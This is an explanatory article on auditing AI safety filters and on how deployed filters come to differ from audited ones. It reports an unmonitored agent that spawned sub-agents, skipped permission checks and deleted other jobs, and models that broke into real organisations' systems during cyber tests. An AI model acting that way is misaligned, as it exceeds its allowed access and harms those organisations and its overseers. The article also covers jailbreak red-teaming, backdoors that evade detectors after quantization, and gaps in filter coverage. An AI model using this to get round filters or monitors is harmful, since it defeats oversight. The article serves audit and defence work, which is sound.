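# When the deployed safety filter is not the version that was audited

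## What does an audit of a safety filter examine?

A safety filter is software that screens the messages between an AI model and its users. It blocks harmful requests before the model answers them, or harmful answers before the user sees them. Companies run filters because models trained to refuse harmful requests usually refuse but sometimes answer them, and because companies can change a filter much faster than they can retrain a model.

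In an audit of a safety filter, people outside the company that runs the filter examine it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define the wider practice as third parties using deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and check its systems against standards. Private firms do this work, as do two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

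Filters change often, so the version an auditor examined (the audited version) can differ from the version that handles users' traffic at a given time (the deployed version). Anyone relying on the audit needs to know which version its findings describe.

### A filter in layers

GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, has a two-tier filter for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the report of test results published with the model, calls this filter a conversation monitor. The first tier is a fast classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, which checks only whether the content concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower language model places the response in OpenAI's taxonomy of cyber threats and blocks it if the taxonomy classes it as high-risk.

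Most conversations have nothing to do with hacking, so the topic classifier sends only a small part of the traffic to the more expensive reasoning model. If the classifier misses a harmful request, the reasoning model never checks it. Suppose the classifier passes on 98% of harmful cyber requests, and the reasoning model blocks 97% of those. Together they block 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%, and improving the reasoning model alone cannot raise that above 98%.

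Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar design. A probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on all traffic and flags anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged traffic, and the filter blocks or allows the request based on both results. On most interfaces, a blocked request is answered by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than refused.

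Two people can also send the same request on the same day and be subject to different filters. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified security professionals help that OpenAI blocks for everyone else. Accounts that trigger the monitoring too often may face stricter blocking or lose access altogether.

### The basic measures

Most classifiers of this kind give each input a score, and the filter blocks the input if the score reaches a threshold. To test how well this works, an auditor needs both harmful and harmless inputs. The figures below are invented and describe a filter that scores inputs from 0 to 1.

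| Setting | Harmful inputs blocked (of 1,000) | Harmless inputs blocked (of 1,000) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.5, all traffic filtered | 950 | 20 | 5% | 2% |
| Threshold 0.8, all traffic filtered | 880 | 5 | 12% | 0.5% |
| Threshold 0.5, 90% of traffic filtered | 855 | 18 | 14.5% | 1.8% |

The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the filter lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it blocks. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 lets through 15 more harmless requests and 70 more harmful ones.

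In the last row, a tenth of the traffic skips the filter, perhaps because it comes through a product that nobody connected to the filter. The filter's coverage is the share of traffic that passes through it. If coverage is *c* and the filter misses a share *m* of the harmful inputs it sees, the whole system's miss rate is 1 − *c*(1 − *m*), which here is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145. This assumes harmful inputs are spread evenly over the traffic. If people with harmful aims find the unfiltered route, everything they send that way gets through.

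All three rows of the table use the same classifier, with identical weights (the numbers set by training). The rows differ in configuration, which is everything besides the weights that affects the filter's decisions, including thresholds, prompts, routing, exemptions for certain customers, and the numerical precision of the computation. If an auditor records the classifier's name but not the configuration, readers can't tell which row the audit covers.

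Testing a filter on equal numbers of harmful and harmless inputs makes measurement convenient, but harmful inputs are much rarer in real traffic. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, a million inputs contain 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks 950 harmful inputs and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 21 of every 22 blocked inputs are harmless. That alone gives providers good reason to keep adjusting their filters. Anthropic reports that it changed Fable 5.1's filters to raise fewer false alarms than those of its predecessor, Fable 5, did at launch.

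A miss rate also covers only one set of test inputs, and an attacker can keep trying others. Auditors therefore add red-teaming, in which people try to make the safeguards fail and report what they achieved and how long it took. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Fable 5.1's classifiers got the maximum score on Anthropic's own test set of harmful cyber exchanges. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, then spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on the same safeguards. It found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that in each case the model had given only help that its policy allows, although four of the sessions ended in a working exploit, with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps. Whether those four count as misses depends on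 the policy, so an auditor needs the policy as well as the filter.

### Auditing the model or auditing the filter

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is the public version, with filters that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those filters for vetted organisations. In one test in Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials with all safeguards off. This result measures the model itself, so readers can infer very little from it about what the public can get from Fable 5.1. Fable's classifiers fired consistently across the cyber capability tests and handed the work to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic concluded that Fable gives no more help with such tasks than Opus 4.8 does, and published no cyber capability scores for Fable.

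The two kinds of audit can also give opposite results. Expert red-teamers attacking GPT-5.5's biological safeguards got harmful answers out of the model with sustained effort, but the safety reasoning classifier caught the serious cases, according to OpenAI. An audit of the model alone would have recorded failures in cases that an audit of the whole system would have counted as blocked.

Even a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the user's text, can change the results considerably. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests with its production filters off. Through the programming interface with no system prompt, 5.33% of responses gave harmful help. When the same model was given a near-final version of the system prompt for claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, the rate fell about elevenfold to 0.47%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from none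 to 0.34%. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI-policy research group GovAI, recommends for similar reasons that companies report the adequacy of safeguards for each major deployment configuration rather than once per model.

### What an auditor may have to work with

Someone testing from an ordinary account can see that a request failed, but often cannot tell whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it. How much more an auditor can learn depends on what the provider shares.

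| What the auditor has | What the auditor can learn | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The live service | What an ordinary account meets on the days of the test | Which layer blocked a request; whether other accounts and products have the same filter |
| A test endpoint (a separate connection for auditors) | How one fixed version behaves under heavy testing | Whether users' traffic meets the same settings |
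| A prototype filter | Faults that the provider can still repair before release | How the released version behaves |
| The classifier's weights | Exactly how it scores any input, as often as the auditor likes | The thresholds, routing and exemptions around it |
| Design documents and policies | Which parts exist and what they should block | Whether the running software matches the documents |
| Logs of real traffic | What the filter did, and how much traffic it covered | Whether the logs are complete; how the filter handles attacks that nobody has tried yet |

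In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access to a model into black-box (sending queries and reading the answers), grey-box (seeing some internal values) and white-box (seeing and modifying everything). They sensibly treat information and time separately, since full access for three days may be worth less than modest access for a month. AISI and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Giving evaluators more access is also risky, because an evaluator with access to the classifiers learns their weak points, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers.

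The fullest public accounts of such access date from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described voluntary work with the two government institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers non-public prototypes of the safeguards, its internal policy guidance, and "helpful-only" models, which are variants with certain guardrails removed. The testers could also read the reasoning that the monitoring models wrote out before reaching a verdict. OpenAI switched off selected safeguards and the system that bans suspicious accounts for them, and built custom configurations so they could follow up on their findings. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI filed more than a dozen detailed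 vulnerability reports. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later attacked the released system, but its work concerned the product's security more than its misuse filters.

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, the filters that Anthropic uses to detect and stop jailbreaks. CAISI and AISI had access to several early versions of the classifiers, models at every level of protection from none to full, design documents, detailed content policies, and the classifiers' scores. A score is much more useful to a tester than a yes or no because it shows how close an input came to the threshold. The testers found faults both before and after deployment, and one universal jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability.

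This kind of access depends on goodwill. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September 2026 that AISI had not been able to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until US officials had checked them. On 12 October the UK government announced that AISI would keep its early access, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, would not guarantee that the arrangement would be permanent.

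### Why testers sometimes want the wrong version

Much of what the institutes received in 2025 was deliberately different from anything a customer could use, because one safety layer can hide faults in another. Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and answers the other 100, and a filter on its answers misses 5% of what it sees. Five harmful answers get out. A tester with only the complete system has five cases to learn from, and can't easily tell what the filter would have done with answers to the other 900 requests. If a helpful-only model answers all 1,000 instead, about 50 answers get through, assuming the filter does equally well on all of them. The same effort turns up ten times as many filter faults. Those faults matter even if the current model's refusals keep them from causing harm, because the next model may refuse less.

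AISI tested with account bans switched off, so it could keep attacking long after an ordinary user would have lost the account. By the end of the most intensive period, finding a universal attack on the full moderation system set off a large number of warnings, and according to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. An attack found under those conditions exposes a real hole in the blocking layer, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often attackers would succeed against the whole service, where the warnings would probably have led to a ban first.

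Testing parts separately can also miss faults in how the system is configured. AISI tested OpenAI's products end to end, with the parts connected as they would be for a user, and found configuration faults that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. Testing the classifier alone could not have found these faults, because the material never reached it. Testers therefore also need the production configuration, which they don't always get. AISI could not verify GPT-5.5's final cyber safeguards because the version it received had a configuration fault.

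### Three claims an audit can make

The most modest claim an auditor can make is that the tested version behaved a certain way under the test conditions. For the hypothetical filter above, an auditor might write that on a given date, at a threshold of 0.5 and with all traffic filtered, the filter missed 50 of 1,000 harmful test inputs. Good test records are enough to support this claim, and it stays true whatever the provider does later.

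To claim that the running system behaves as it did in the test, the auditor has to show that the test results apply to live traffic. If the provider has since raised the threshold to 0.8, the miss rate on the same inputs is 12%, and a statement that the service misses 5% is false even though the audit's measurements were correct. Testing the live service helps, but only for the accounts and days the test covers. For other accounts and days, the auditor needs some evidence that the audited and deployed versions are the same, or that the differences don't matter. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by the level of assurance they provide, and they include statistical comparison of audited and deployed models among the methods for the second of their four levels.

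No batch of test inputs can establish that a provider keeps its filter effective, because that depends on the company's conduct over months. An auditor would have to look at who may change a threshold, what triggers a new round of tests, and whether anyone checks that all traffic still passes through the filter. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* uses the term "maintenance safeguards" for measures that ensure other protections stay effective over time. It asks developers to plan regular reassessments and to explain to outside reviewers why their safeguards meet the stated requirements and will continue to meet them.

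## How do the audited and deployed versions come to differ?

The deployed filter usually comes to differ from the audited one through ordinary engineering. Staff retrain the classifier, shrink it to save money, move a threshold, or forget to connect the filter to a new product. Some of these changes produce a new classifier. Others alter only the configuration, so comparing the audited and deployed classifier files would not reveal them. A provider could also deceive an auditor, but the two best-documented cases, which OpenAI disclosed in April 2026 and Anthropic in August 2026, involved no known intent to deceive.

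### Retrained classifiers

Providers retrain their classifiers as they learn of new attacks. In the August 2026 text of its Responsible Scaling Policy, archived by ConductAtlas, Anthropic commits to updating its classifiers regularly with data from monitoring, incident response, bug bounties and red-teaming. The faults that auditors report therefore contribute to updates that replace the version they audited.

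Retraining can change decisions that nobody meant to change. Suppose engineers add 500 examples of a new attack to the training data, along with harmless requests that resemble it. Training adjusts weights throughout the classifier, so its scores shift even on inputs unrelated to the new attack. An older attack that scored 0.55 may now score 0.45. Engineers normally test for such regressions, but only on the inputs they have kept.

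A new AI model can also require a new filter. A probe like Anthropic's reads the model's internal activations, which differ from one model to the next, so engineers have to train a new version even if the policy on what to block stays the same. A classifier that reads only text can carry over, though the new model may write in ways that were rare in the classifier's training data.

A model's name doesn't identify which version was tested. When OpenAI compares GPT-5.5 with earlier models, it uses the latest versions of those models and warns that the scores may differ slightly from those it published at launch. Tests before a release often cover an unfinished version. Apollo Research examined what OpenAI calls a representative checkpoint of GPT-5.5, meaning a saved copy that resembles the final model. Anthropic reviews its models before letting its own staff use them, but the blogger thezvi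 (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the evidence for those reviews comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints.

### Compressed classifiers

A filter adds cost and delay to every message it screens, so engineers have good reason to run a cheaper copy of the classifier they developed. They usually make this copy by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. With 8 bits instead of 16, a weight can take only 256 values. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, so rounding changes each weight by up to 0.004.

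The errors from rounding millions of weights partly cancel, and most scores hardly move. But an input that scored 0.503 before rounding may score 0.497 afterward, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would then stop blocking it. Plainly harmful requests tend to score well above the threshold, so rounding rarely changes whether they are blocked. It may matter more for attacks, because someone who keeps trying until a request gets through can easily end up with one that scores just under the threshold.

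Engineers can also prune a classifier by deleting weights, or distil it by training a smaller model to reproduce the larger one's outputs. The distilled model has entirely different weights. It agrees with the original on inputs like those in its training data but may disagree on unusual ones.

Studies of how compression affects language model safety have given mixed results. In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong and colleagues (2024) applied five compression methods to three models and scored them on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Quantization to 4 bits largely preserved the original models' scores, and moderate quantization improved some, including fairness. Scores fell considerably at 3 bits, and pruning half the weights also did serious damage. A provider who tells an auditor only that the deployed filter is "compressed" has left out the method and degree of compression, both of which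 affected the scores in this study.

Two versions of a filter can also have similar average scores but make different decisions on individual inputs. In *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta and colleagues found that compressed models with almost the same accuracy as the originals still answered many questions differently, because about as many answers had changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right. A filter could likewise keep its 5% miss rate after compression but miss different inputs, which would make the auditor's list of known failures out of date. Few providers publish the disagreement rate, which is the share of inputs on which two versions decide differently.

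Few measurements exist of how compression affects guard models, the language models built specifically to act as safety filters. Meta's *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024) reports that a 4-bit guard about a seventh of the original's size matched or beat the original's moderation scores. Meta had also pruned and distilled the guard, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of lower precision. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) describes a distilled guard with 435 million parameters that did about as well on standard tests as guards with more than 7 billion. Both results are encouraging, but both teams set out to build a good small guard and tuned it for that purpose, so the results are weaker evidence about what happens when an engineer quantizes an existing filter to cut costs. Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how well either kind of filter withstands a persistent attacker. Studies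 from 2025 and 2026 that replay the same attacks on a guard before and after compression remain scarce.

Quantization can prevent an auditor's tools from detecting a backdoor in a classifier. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted during training, that a secret trigger sets off. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested five defences against backdoors on image classifiers. After 8-bit quantization, all five had a detection rate of zero, while the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. An auditor who used one of these tools on the compressed file would have missed it. The experiments covered only image classifiers and one standard kind of backdoor, so they are no evidence that quantization raises the miss rate of a text filter. They do give auditors a reason to ask for the weights from before and after quantization.

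### Thresholds, prompts and policies

Moving a threshold takes one edit to a settings file, and in the hypothetical filter above that edit more than doubled the miss rate.

Filters built on language models have another setting, the written policy that tells the model what to block. The second tier of GPT-5.5's cyber filter resembles gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that reads a policy along with the text it classifies. Rewriting one paragraph of such a policy can change the filter's decisions across a whole category of requests without changing its weights. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI extended its monitoring to restrict large-scale automated searches for software flaws, and the chaining of several flaws into one attack, for anyone outside its trusted-access programme.

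A change of policy also changes what counts as an error. If a provider decides to allow a certain kind of laboratory advice, an answer that used to count as a miss when the filter let it through now counts as a correct decision. Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone comparing miss rates from before and after such a change needs to know which policy each test used, because a looser policy can lower the miss rate even if the filter hasn't improved.

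### Routing and staged rollouts

Engineers at large services usually send a new filter a small share of the traffic, watch for problems, and then increase the share. During this rollout, which can take days or weeks, the service has two deployed versions. If the system assigns versions by account, an auditor with one account gets the same version every time and sees no sign of the other. Even an auditor with five accounts will probably miss a new version that is on 10% of accounts, since the chance that all five get the old one is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%.

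Routing also determines what happens when a filter fails. If the classifier takes too long to respond, the system can block the message, which annoys users, or let it through unscreened. An auditor who tests on a quiet endpoint may never see these timeouts, even though users encounter them regularly at the busiest hour of the day.

Differences between products, which providers often call surfaces, can also be accidental. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic found shortly after launching Claude Fable 5 that a bug had weakened one of its protections on a single surface for a few days. The protection rewrites some of the model's visible reasoning so that competitors can't use it to train their own models. Although it isn't a safety filter, engineers connect filters to products in much the same way. Anyone testing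 another surface would have found the protection working.

Production conditions are hard to reproduce even when there is no bug. To predict how often GPT-5.5 would produce disallowed content, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 generate a new final reply to each, and labelled the results automatically. It also compared new replies from GPT-5.4 Thinking with that model's real replies to users. The rates of disallowed content differed, although the model and the mix of conversations were the same. OpenAI attributes such errors partly to changes over time in traffic and in its own labelling, and partly to the difficulty of recreating the settings in which people use the model. OpenAI ran these tests without the model's filters, but an auditor who recreates a filter's production environment on a test endpoint has the same difficulty.

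### The GPT-5.5 fix that AISI could not check

Before GPT-5.5's release, AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert red-teaming. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. AISI could not verify whether the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration issue, which OpenAI does not describe.

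AISI's finding thus applies to safeguards that OpenAI had replaced by launch. OpenAI's evidence for the launch configuration comes from separate campaigns in which external red-teamers attacked the cyber safeguards with prompts chosen to test the boundary of its policy. The results helped OpenAI compare successive configurations. OpenAI reports that the safeguards in the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from these campaigns, but it does not report the same for AISI's universal jailbreak.

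Engineers can easily rerun the known attacks after every change, and if even one still works, the fix has failed. Blocking them all is much weaker evidence that the fix succeeded, because the developer knew about the attacks while choosing the final configuration. The developer may have closed the underlying weakness, or may only have made the filter recognise those particular attacks, in which case a modest variation could get through.

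A fresh search can tell these two outcomes apart because it measures how hard the next attack is to find. A rough model assumes that experts find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of one every *τ* hours, so the probability that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−*T*/*τ*). If the updated safeguards were still as weak as the ones AISI broke, *τ* would be about 6, and the probability of finding none in 18 hours would be e^(−3), or about 5%. Eighteen hours without a success would have been fairly good evidence that OpenAI's updates had helped. The exact figure is unreliable, though, because the estimate of *τ* rests on a single success and testers improve with practice.

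Fixes can vary widely in how much they improve a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 for certain kinds of harmful request. An improvement of that size would have raised GPT-5.5's figure from six hours to 240, while a fix that blocked only the known attack might have left it near six. The known attack would have failed in both cases, so replaying it could not have shown how much the safeguard had improved.

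The campaigns' results may well reflect a real improvement, since OpenAI says that later configurations also resisted previously observed jailbreak strategies better. But AISI, the only party known to have broken the whole cyber filter in that round of testing, never got a working copy of the replacement. To test it, AISI needed a correctly configured system and a few more days, which better record-keeping would not have provided.

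### Exemptions for some users

Filters hinder people with good reasons to do dangerous-looking work, so providers exempt some of them. Anthropic explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that cyber evaluators and some early-access partners work under different arrangements from the public. Even an accurate audit of the public service may not apply to these users.

Exempt traffic may be a small share of the total, but it contains an unusual amount of risky work. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests in outside organisations' environments and broken into the real systems of three organisations. Between 25 and 28 July, according to ai.rud.is, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times on several models. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions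 against real targets on the live internet, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. Although these runs don't indicate what a customer behind the filters would encounter, they show why an audit should include the number of exempt accounts and the name of whoever approves them.

After the July incidents, Anthropic asked all outside testers who receive unreleased models with lighter cyber protections to agree to a list of recommended precautions. It is also building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weakened protections.

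An accident of this kind has happened at Anthropic. An employee whose AI use was outside the company's automated monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions that nobody had revisited led the agent to start further agents, which were also unmonitored and skipped the usual permission checks. One of them deleted many other jobs, which is how Anthropic found out, according to ai.rud.is. The agent had probably meant to delete only its own jobs, but Anthropic can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

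A customer's contract can also create an exemption. Anthropic has agreed not to keep any data from some of its customers. A classifier can still screen each of their messages as it arrives, but a system that looks for suspicious patterns over several weeks can't work without stored data. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because some attacks only become visible across many requests. Until that change is complete, customers screened by identical classifiers can have quite different chances of being caught misusing a model, depending on whether their data is kept.

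### Traffic that never reaches the filter

Some gaps in coverage are deliberate. Anthropic uses monitors to check its employees' use of AI after the fact, and to save money it has them examine only a sample of some traffic. The monitor for impactful actions by common coding agents covers 25%, and the rate for other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use is 0.2%. At 0.2%, a single harmful exchange has a 1 in 500 chance of being examined, and the chance that at least one of ten separate harmful exchanges is examined is about 2%. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. Testing such a monitor on stored transcripts would measure how accurately it classifies the exchanges it is given, but would miss the larger problem that it is never given most of this traffic.

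The longest known gap in a blocking filter was accidental. Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web reports that from then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic assessment of the dangers from its models.

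The cause was a flag (a setting attached to each request) that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag switched off both blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have caught, so no suspicious exchange reached a reviewer. The classifiers worked normally for ordinary customers throughout.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic says many of these vendors had no screening that could have kept out someone seeking a biological or chemical weapon, and concedes that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of them.

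Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message humans sent in the period and flag harmful biological content. The Next Web's account gives the following breakdown.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Flagged as high-risk | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |
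| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The staff found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful ends. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it believes real help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. Thezvi doubts this, because a group that has solved most of its problems might need only one good answer to solve the one it is stuck on.

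The review is good evidence against widespread misuse but weaker evidence against a few careful offenders. Staff read only the transcripts that Sonnet 5 had flagged, so they didn't read any that it missed. The red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention, because red-teamers have a ready excuse for asking about weapons and Anthropic had named their job as a route to misuse. If ten of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten more than 40% of the time.

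Anthropic also corrected its previous Risk Report, from February 2026, which had not accounted for the human-feedback platforms. In that report, it rated the risk from its models' help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as very low. It now says the risk at the time was low. Anthropic writes that the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

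A filter that blocks too much generates complaints within hours, but when a filter is missing, users get their answers and have no reason to complain. Thezvi cites another example from the same document, in which filters that should have kept certain transcripts out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models before anyone noticed. If someone claimed to have got past Anthropic's classifiers, thezvi would think it quite likely that the person had gone around them without needing a jailbreak.

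Unauthorized people can also use an unfiltered route to a model. In April 2026 an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

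Expert testing of the classifiers would not have revealed the eleven-month gap. The gap was already four months old when Anthropic described CAISI's and AISI's work on its classifiers in September 2025. The two institutes had looked for ways to defeat the classifiers, and their findings still applied to any traffic the classifiers screened. But someone also had to check which traffic was being screened. The logs of blocked requests would have been little help, because a platform with the filter switched off produces the same empty log as a platform where nobody asks for anything harmful. Comparing the number of exchanges the models had handled with the number the classifiers had screened would have shown a difference of 133 million.

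## When do audit results still hold for a changed filter?

An audit's results can still describe a changed filter if we know how often the audited and deployed versions disagree, and on which inputs. When both versions make the same decision on an input, both are right or both are wrong, so only the disagreements can change the miss rate.

### How far the miss rate can move

Suppose both versions judge the same set of harmful inputs. Let *A* be the audited version's miss rate and *D* the deployed version's. Some inputs that the audited version blocked may now get through; call their share *u*. The deployed version may also block some inputs that used to get through; call their share *v*. Then

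*D* = *A* + *u* − *v*

The disagreement rate on these inputs is *u* + *v*. Neither share can be negative, so *D* and *A* can't differ by more than *u* + *v*. If the audited version missed 20 of 1,000 harmful inputs (2%) and the versions disagree on 10 (1%), the deployed version misses between 10 and 30 (1% to 3%).

In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) proves a general form of this bound. The average error of two classifiers differs by at most their disagreement rate times the penalty for the worst single mistake, provided that the penalty depends only on the decision and the correct answer. People comparing two versions therefore need to label only the inputs on which the versions disagree. For harmless updates with moderate disagreement, this method needed a median of 327 human labels to certify an update, compared with 2,906 when labelling inputs regardless of agreement.

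On harmful inputs the correct decision is always to block, so a high disagreement rate between the two versions can by itself prove that the filter got worse. Suppose the audited version missed 2% of harmful inputs. The deployed version can newly block at most that 2%, so if the two versions disagree on 5%, at least 3% must be new misses. The deployed miss rate is then between 3% and 7%. In general, the deployed version misses more harmful inputs than the audited version if the disagreement rate is more than twice the audited miss rate.

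Two filters with similar miss rates, however, can still disagree on many inputs, as the compressed models in Dutta and colleagues' tests showed. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two classifiers with 90% and 91% accuracy, which could disagree on 1% to 19% of inputs. The range can be much wider for real safety filters. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), a small filter distilled from Meta's Llama Guard 3 blocked 70.8% of 5,761 harmful prompts, and the original blocked 73.6%. The original missed 1,520 prompts and the copy missed 1,683, so they disagreed on at least 163 prompts and could have disagreed on as many as 3,203.

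The bound applies only to the population of inputs on which both rates were measured, and a filter's miss rate can change greatly with the wording of harmful requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested filters on three wordings of the same 647 harmful requests. At the same threshold, Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of the requests in one wording and 94% in another. If an auditor measured a 2% miss rate on one wording and the provider measured 1% disagreement on another, their sum of 3% is not a valid bound on the changed filter's miss rate for either wording.

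An average over all harmful inputs can also hide a large change in one category. If requests about biological weapons make up 5% of a harmful test set, and the two versions disagree on 1% of the whole set, they could disagree on as much as 20% of the biological weapons requests. *SafeVision* (2025) reports a milder case in an image filter whose developers stored part of its working memory at 4-bit precision. The average of eleven scores fell by less than 0.03, but one fell from 0.970 to 0.878. Checking whether an audit finding about biological weapons still holds therefore requires comparing the versions on inputs about biological weapons.

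### Agreement on ordinary traffic

A provider can most easily compare the two versions by running both on live traffic and measuring how often they agree. But a high agreement rate can be almost useless for estimating the miss rate. If one input in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect filter blocks only that one. A filter that blocks nothing agrees with the perfect filter on 99.9% of inputs, even though it misses every harmful one.

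If the audited and deployed versions disagree on a share *t* of all traffic, and a share *p* of the traffic is harmful, they could disagree on as much as *t*/*p* of the harmful inputs, because all the disagreements might fall there. To guarantee at most 1% disagreement on harmful inputs when *p* is 1 in 1,000, the provider would have to show that the versions disagree on no more than 1 in 100,000 inputs overall.

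The same problem affects methods that certify updates from unlabelled traffic. Balachandran's method certifies an update when the disagreement rate between the old and new filters is clearly below the permitted loss of accuracy. At a tolerance of one percentage point, 56% of the harmless updates in the main experiments passed without any human labels. But replacing a perfect filter with one that blocks nothing lowers accuracy on the traffic above by only 0.1 percentage points, so that replacement would pass too. The method also allows a separate verdict for each slice of traffic, which would solve the problem if one slice held the harmful inputs, but someone would first have to find or write enough of them.

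Doctors have long faced this problem with diagnostic tests for rare diseases. In *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024) warn that little can be learned about a test from overall accuracy alone, because it doesn't show how the errors divide between missed cases and false alarms. Ordinary traffic is still the right place to compare the two filters' false-alarm rates, since nearly all of it is harmless.

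### How many inputs a comparison needs

Testing a sample of inputs can't show that two versions of a filter agree on every input. If they disagree on a share *d* of harmful inputs, the chance of finding no disagreement in *n* independent harmful inputs is (1 − *d*)^*n*. When a test finds none, setting this chance to 5% and solving for *d* gives its upper limit at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the same limit for the rate of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had. For more than about 30 inputs, 3/*n* is a good approximation.

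If the audited and deployed filters agree on 300 harmful inputs, that puts their disagreement rate on harmful inputs below about 1%, and agreement on 3,000 puts it below 0.1%. In ordinary traffic where one input in 1,000 is harmful, a provider would need about 300,000 inputs without a disagreement to establish the same 1% limit.

The audited miss rate also has sampling error. If the auditor found 20 misses in 1,000 inputs, the true rate could reasonably be between 1.2% and 3.1%. Adding the 1% upper limit on disagreement between the two versions gives an upper limit of about 4.1% on the deployed version's miss rate. The chance that the 3.1% limit, the 1% limit or both are wrong is at most 7.5%, the sum of their separate chances of being wrong.

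More often, the versions disagree on a few inputs, and the auditor wants to know whether the miss rate has risen. Suppose it has gone from 2% to 3%, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting this (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed, using a two-sided test. If the two versions are tested on separate samples, the standard formula in Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), *Statistical primer*, gives about 3,800 harmful inputs per version, or 7,600 in total.

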